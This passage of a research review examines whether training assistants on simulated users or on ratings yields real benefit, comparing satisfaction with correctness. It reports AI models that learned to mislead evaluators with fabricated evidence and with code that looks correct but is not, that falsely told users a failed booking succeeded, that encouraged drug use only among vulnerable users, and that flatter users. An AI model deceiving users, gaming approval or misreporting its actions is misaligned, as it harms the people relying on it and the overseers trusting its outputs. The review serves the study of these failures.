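| Fixing software | Higher rating, uncertain | More questions that took effort to answer | No detectable change |
| Building in Minecraft | More helpful than the comparison helper | Fewer blocks than when building alone | None separate from effort |
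| *Overcooked*, varied partners | Preferred, narrowly | None separate from the result | More soups |

TownInfo's completion figure is in the second column because Lemon and colleagues based it on users' own reports. It rose while the same users' preference scores didn't, so a person's two opinions of the same conversation can differ.

The writing trials collected only opinions about the replies or the finished text. One participant in the trial by Suh and colleagues chose a reply because it was "a slightly longer letter", which that person wanted.

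In the photograph trial, M R and colleagues measured the result and the effort but not satisfaction. They acknowledge that a higher similarity score doesn't establish that people were more satisfied.

Four trials measured both users' opinions and results judged by an outside standard. With the broadband system, results improved but ratings didn't. With the music player and the coding assistant, ratings rose without a detectable improvement in results. Both rose in the cooking game. Four trials are too few to estimate how often satisfaction and results improve together, but they show that the two don't always do so. None of the ten trials measured how often people decided correctly, so evidence on that must come from experiments about approval itself.

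### Approval rose and correctness hardly changed

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early demonstration. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is then trained to raise the predicted rating.

The second model is a simulated rater. It scores a finished answer but never replies, makes another request or shows impatience, so it isn't a simulated user like those in the trials above. The LLM judges in CollabLLM and in Suh's experiment do a similar job. Wen's findings therefore concern the source of the reward and have little bearing on how realistic the practice conversations are.

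Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 people had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, with the option of running it on their own tests. The researchers trained one question-answering model on a simulated rater built from judgements of similar arguments, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. For programming, they imitated a hurried human checker by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

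| Source of reward | Rise in approval | People's error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. With two possible answers, random guessing gives an error rate of 50%, so people who judged the first trained model did worse than chance. Carelessness doesn't explain these errors, because evaluators earned more for correct judgements, used the full three minutes with both versions of the question-answering model, and spent slightly longer testing the trained model's programs than the initial model's (558 seconds against 540).

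Training had made the models' answers harder to check. Their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more convincing made-up evidence. Their faulty programs had fewer separate parts and more tangled logic, so people relied on running a few tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The initial model's program passed 58.3%, was clearly laid out, and had a mistake that people could easily find.

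Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers. These models got more answers right, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, training had not rewarded the model for explaining its answers well, and its unconvincing explanations left people unsure. A developer who looked only at approval would have preferred the models that misled people to the more accurate ones.

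These models had 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators worked under time limits and couldn't ask follow-up questions. Someone with an hour and a reason to care about the answer would probably catch more errors. But the finding also affects how to interpret some automatic tests of assistants trained on simulated users. Suh and colleagues defend their main benchmark, WildBench, partly by noting that its scores account for 94% of the variation in models' Chatbot Arena ratings. That is good evidence that WildBench tracks what voters like, but weaker evidence that it tracks correctness, since training on the same kind of votes produced one of Wen's misleading models.

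### When the simulated user also gives the rating

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a training loop closer to that of the other experiments. Language models supplied the user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and in two of the four settings they also wrote the user's next message. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on its own best-rated and worst-rated replies, then repeated the process with the resulting model.

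In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating when the assistant admitted it, so the assistant learned to say the booking had gone through. When the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant learned the subtler tactic of casting doubt on the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

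In another setting, users described a temptation such as drug use, and some rewarded the assistant for encouraging it. The assistant learned to encourage those users and gave the others sensible advice, even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement.

Simple arithmetic explains why such a small share is enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that encouragement raises the rating by 1 point among a share q of users and lowers it by 1 point among everyone else. An assistant that encourages everybody changes its average reward by

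q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

which is positive only if q is more than 50%. An assistant that can recognise the vulnerable users and encourages only them gains q, which is positive however small the group is. Average satisfaction then rises and nobody's rating falls.

Williams and colleagues explain that they used simulated users instead of real people because repeatedly releasing the models and collecting ratings would have been very costly and might have been unethical in these settings. They designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how many real users would. But the trained models often scored about the same as before on standard tests of flattery and toxic language, so a developer might get little warning of the bad behaviour.

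In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering. The company attributed this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025, *Invisible Saboteurs*). Those ratings came from real users, so a more realistic simulated user wouldn't have solved the problem.

### Flattering assistants and people's judgement

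Sycophancy is the habit of agreeing with users or praising them at the expense of accuracy. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 varied how sycophantic an assistant was and recorded what people thought of it, how well they judged, or both. The researchers changed the assistants' behaviour with written instructions, without any training on simulated users. The results therefore show how people respond to a sycophantic assistant, but not whether training on simulated users would make an assistant sycophantic.

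People often prefer flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) had 500 people talk to three unlabeled assistants, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and choose one to continue with. The flattering assistant got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third it would have got from an even split. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often mentioned objective advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), where people discussed personal conflicts, trust in the flattering model was 6% to 9% higher. Such conflicts seldom have a correct answer, though, so that experiment measures changed attitudes more than mistakes.

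Ratings and results differed most clearly in the experiment by Bo and colleagues. Twenty-four students new to machine learning tried to repair two faulty models, with a different chatbot for each. When a student stated a misconception, one chatbot tended to endorse it and the other to correct it. Students achieved 49.3% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 4.8% with the flattering one. They rated the two equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% said they noticed no difference.

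The set-up favoured the correcting chatbot. A hidden step compared each question with the known solutions and passed on any misconception it found, which an ordinary assistant couldn't do. The students also wrote down their theories before they started, which gave the flattering chatbot plenty to agree with. The size of the gap is therefore specific to this experiment. The students' failure to notice the gap is more worrying, because those who did worse had no complaints for a satisfaction survey to pick up.

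### How agreement can mislead a careful person

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on vanity or laziness. Suppose someone forms a hypothesis h* from some early evidence d₀ and tells the assistant. An impartial assistant would draw its next example from the world. A sycophantic one draws an example d₁ that fits h*. If the person takes the example as impartial evidence and updates correctly, then on average

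E[ p(h | d₀, d₁) ] = p(h | d₀)

Here p(h | d₀) is the probability the person gives to any hypothesis h before seeing the example. The left side is the probability afterwards, averaged over the guesses people might start from and the examples they might get. People as a group get no closer to the truth, but each person keeps seeing examples that fit their own guess and becomes surer of it.

Batista and Griffiths tested this with a number puzzle. The hidden rule was that all three numbers had to be even, and everyone started with 2-4-6. Many people in such puzzles guess a narrower rule, such as numbers that go up by two. For example, the even numbers up to 100 form 125,000 ordered triples if repeats are allowed, of which 48 go up by two. A person who assumes the assistant picks at random from the triples the rule allows will see 8-10-12 as about 2,600 times likelier under the narrow rule than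 under the true one (125,000/48). The reasoning is sound, but the assumption is false because the assistant didn't pick at random.

The experiment had 557 participants, who saw three sequences each.

| How the assistant chose examples | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% |
| No instruction, told to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% |
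| Ordinary GPT-5.1, no instruction | 5.9% |

Discovery was about as low with the ordinary model as with the one told to confirm people's guesses, and confidence rose by a similar amount. Extra praise didn't lower discovery further, which suggests that the choice of examples caused the harm here, not the friendly tone. The study measured confidence, not satisfaction. In the random group, where people learned most, 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the assistant confirmed. This difference hints at how people felt, though it has other possible explanations.

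### Evidence that flattery does less harm

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a much larger and broader experiment, with more reassuring results. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, including investments, forecasts and gifts to strangers. They first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without help, after talking to an ordinary AI model, or after talking to one instructed to flatter more.

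The ordinary model was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning. Yet its advice brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82.3% of the 249 researchers who predicted the outcome expected it to push them further apart. On tasks with a correct answer, people who got its advice were also more accurate than those without help, by 0.12 standard deviations.

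People found the more sycophantic version of the model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though this difference is weak. The sycophantic version brought people with opposing leanings together less than the ordinary model did, but it didn't drive them apart.

These findings conflict less with the others than they seem to. In the number puzzle, the person needed examples that would expose a wrong guess, and the assistant gave almost none. In the economic tasks, even a biased conversation contained useful facts, and people could allow for the bias. Conlon and Schwardmann found that choices moved closer together when the model mentioned more opposing arguments and objective facts. The effect was larger among people who used AI at least weekly, which fits the idea that experienced users discount flattery. The harm seems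 to depend on how much useful information the user receives and on whether the user expects bias.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* supports the view that more flattery stops raising ratings beyond some point. Two hundred people discussed policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version was instructed to judge claims on their merits while staying respectful. When a simulated questioner kept pressing for a wrong answer, that version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary model 59.6% and the most flattering version 8.7%. People rated their satisfaction at 3.76 out of 5 with the objective version and 4.41 with the ordinary model. Ratings for the most flattering version were not significantly higher than for the ordinary model.

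People therefore gave lower ratings to the version that gave in least often, but did not give higher ratings to the one that gave in almost every time. The accuracy figures and the ratings came from different tasks, so nobody in the experiment knowingly preferred a wrong answer. The instructions also changed tone and agreement together, and people may have disliked how the objective version disagreed more than the disagreement itself. If so, developers could improve how it disagrees without losing accuracy. In the separate email-writing experiment, the objective version's effect on the final text's score, relative to the ordinary model's, was between −0.13 and +0.18 on a scale of 0 to 5. This rules out a large benefit from franker feedback, at least for short emails graded by a language model.

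The important unknown for training in simulation is what makes a simulated user approve of an assistant. If approval falls whenever the assistant disagrees, training will discourage the assistant from correcting users. If tone doesn't affect approval, training may produce an assistant that real people find cold and stop consulting. The trials in the opening table didn't test either possibility.

### When the user's opinion is part of the result

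The case for letting writers judge their own documents also applies to planning. A family that likes its holiday plan already has some of what it asked for, even if an outside expert would rate the plan poorly.

This argument is strongest when the goal is the user's own. Many of the trials assigned users a goal and then measured their satisfaction. A TownInfo user told to find a central hotel at any price wasn't planning a trip, so their satisfaction couldn't show whether the hotel suited them. The writing trials are in between, since people picked a topic from a list and filled in the details themselves.

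Ratings given at the end of a chat can also come too early. A traveller can judge a plan better after the journey, when they know whether they missed a connection. A follow-up question a week later would take little effort and would still let the user be the judge. It would be especially useful for advice, because people often learn how good it was only after acting on it.

Saved time counts as a benefit without any theory of what people really want. In the photograph trial, people saved time and also got a closer match. In CollabLLM's trial, the two minutes saved are worth having if the documents were equally good, but there was no independent measure of quality, so writers could have saved time by leaving in something they would have wanted to fix.

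### How many people would a trial of decisions need?

A trial that counts correct decisions can easily miss a real benefit. Suppose a share p₁ of people decide correctly with the initial model and a share p₂ with the trained one. With one decision per person, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For a rise from 60% to 70%, the square is about 7.85, the bracket is 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45, and the denominator is 0.1² = 0.01, so the trial needs about 350 people per group. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% takes about 1,470 per group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

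The formula also works in reverse, to show what a trial of a given size could detect.

| People per group | Smallest rise from 60% that the trial would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 25 | to about 92% |
| 60 | to about 82% |
| 100 | to about 78% |
| 350 | to 70% |
| 1,470 | to 65% |

DiscoverLLM's trial had about 25 people per assistant, CollabLLM's had about 60, and the software trial had about 100 sessions. Trials this small could reliably detect only very large improvements in how often people made correct decisions.

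Realistic effects may well be small. Conlon and Schwardmann found that having an AI adviser, rather than none, improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. For a yes-or-no decision that people get right 60% of the time, that would be a gain of about six percentage points. The difference between two versions of the same adviser could easily be smaller.

Researchers can recruit fewer people by having each person make several decisions. If everyone makes m decisions, and ρ is the correlation between two decisions by the same person, a trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many decisions as the formula gives. With ten decisions each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% then takes about 670 decisions per group, or 67 people. The decisions have to be separate enough that people don't learn from the first how to make the rest.

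Having everyone use both assistants also helps, because it removes differences between people. Bo and colleagues calculated that, with this design, 24 students would be enough to detect a difference of 0.6 standard deviations. They found that students rated both chatbots alike. By the same calculation, though, detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in the ratings would have taken about 200 students, so the study could have missed a slight preference for either chatbot.

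Showing that a faster assistant does no harm is just as hard. Ruling out a drop of more than five percentage points from a starting level of 60% takes about 1,500 people per group, even if the two assistants are equally good. A finding of "no significant difference" in quality from a trial of 60 people therefore doesn't show that the assistant saved time without making decisions worse.

### Minimum lengths, paid work and single sessions

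The writing trials required people to continue for at least five or eight exchanges, but real conversations are usually shorter. Suh and colleagues limited their simulated conversations to five exchanges because 91% of the real ones in WildChat were no longer than that. In the email experiment of *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, people averaged about three exchanges, with a required minimum of two.

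Requiring a minimum number of exchanges tests how every assistant handles a longer conversation, but it hides which ones could have finished early. With a minimum of eight, an assistant that produces an acceptable draft after two exchanges gets the same count as one that needs six. The later ratings then come partly from people who would already have left. Assistants that keep offering questions and suggestions may do well under these rules because participants have to fill the remaining turns. In the photograph trial, people could stop when they liked, so the smaller number of questions there was the choice of real users.

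Payment also changes behaviour, because crowd workers have a reason to finish quickly and don't have to live with the outcome. M R and colleagues promised a $2 bonus for good results to keep people from rushing, and eventually paid it to everyone. A bonus can encourage effort, but it doesn't give workers the same stake as someone who will send the letter or spend the money. People with more at stake might check the assistant's work more carefully, which would reduce the harm from a persuasive wrong answer. They might also put up with more questions. It is therefore hard to guess in which direction using paid workers skews the results.

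Nearly all the trials lasted a single session, and people can rate an unusual assistant higher because it is new or lower because they aren't used to it. Practice might also affect how much an assistant helps. NJFun, a telephone system that predates TownInfo, learned its policy from real callers. On their first two tasks, callers did slightly worse with the learned policy, though that difference could be chance. The policy significantly improved task completion from a caller's third task onwards, so a trial that stopped after two tasks would have missed the benefit.

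Some drawbacks also appear outside the conversation, so a rating given at the end of a chat can't include them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, people in the flattering condition reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions.

The recent writing trials also lack a comparison with an assistant trained on real conversations. Suh and colleagues trained one but tested it only automatically. Logs of real conversations show what people typed next but seldom what they decided or how it turned out, so an assistant trained on them could learn to please users just as easily as one trained on simulated users.
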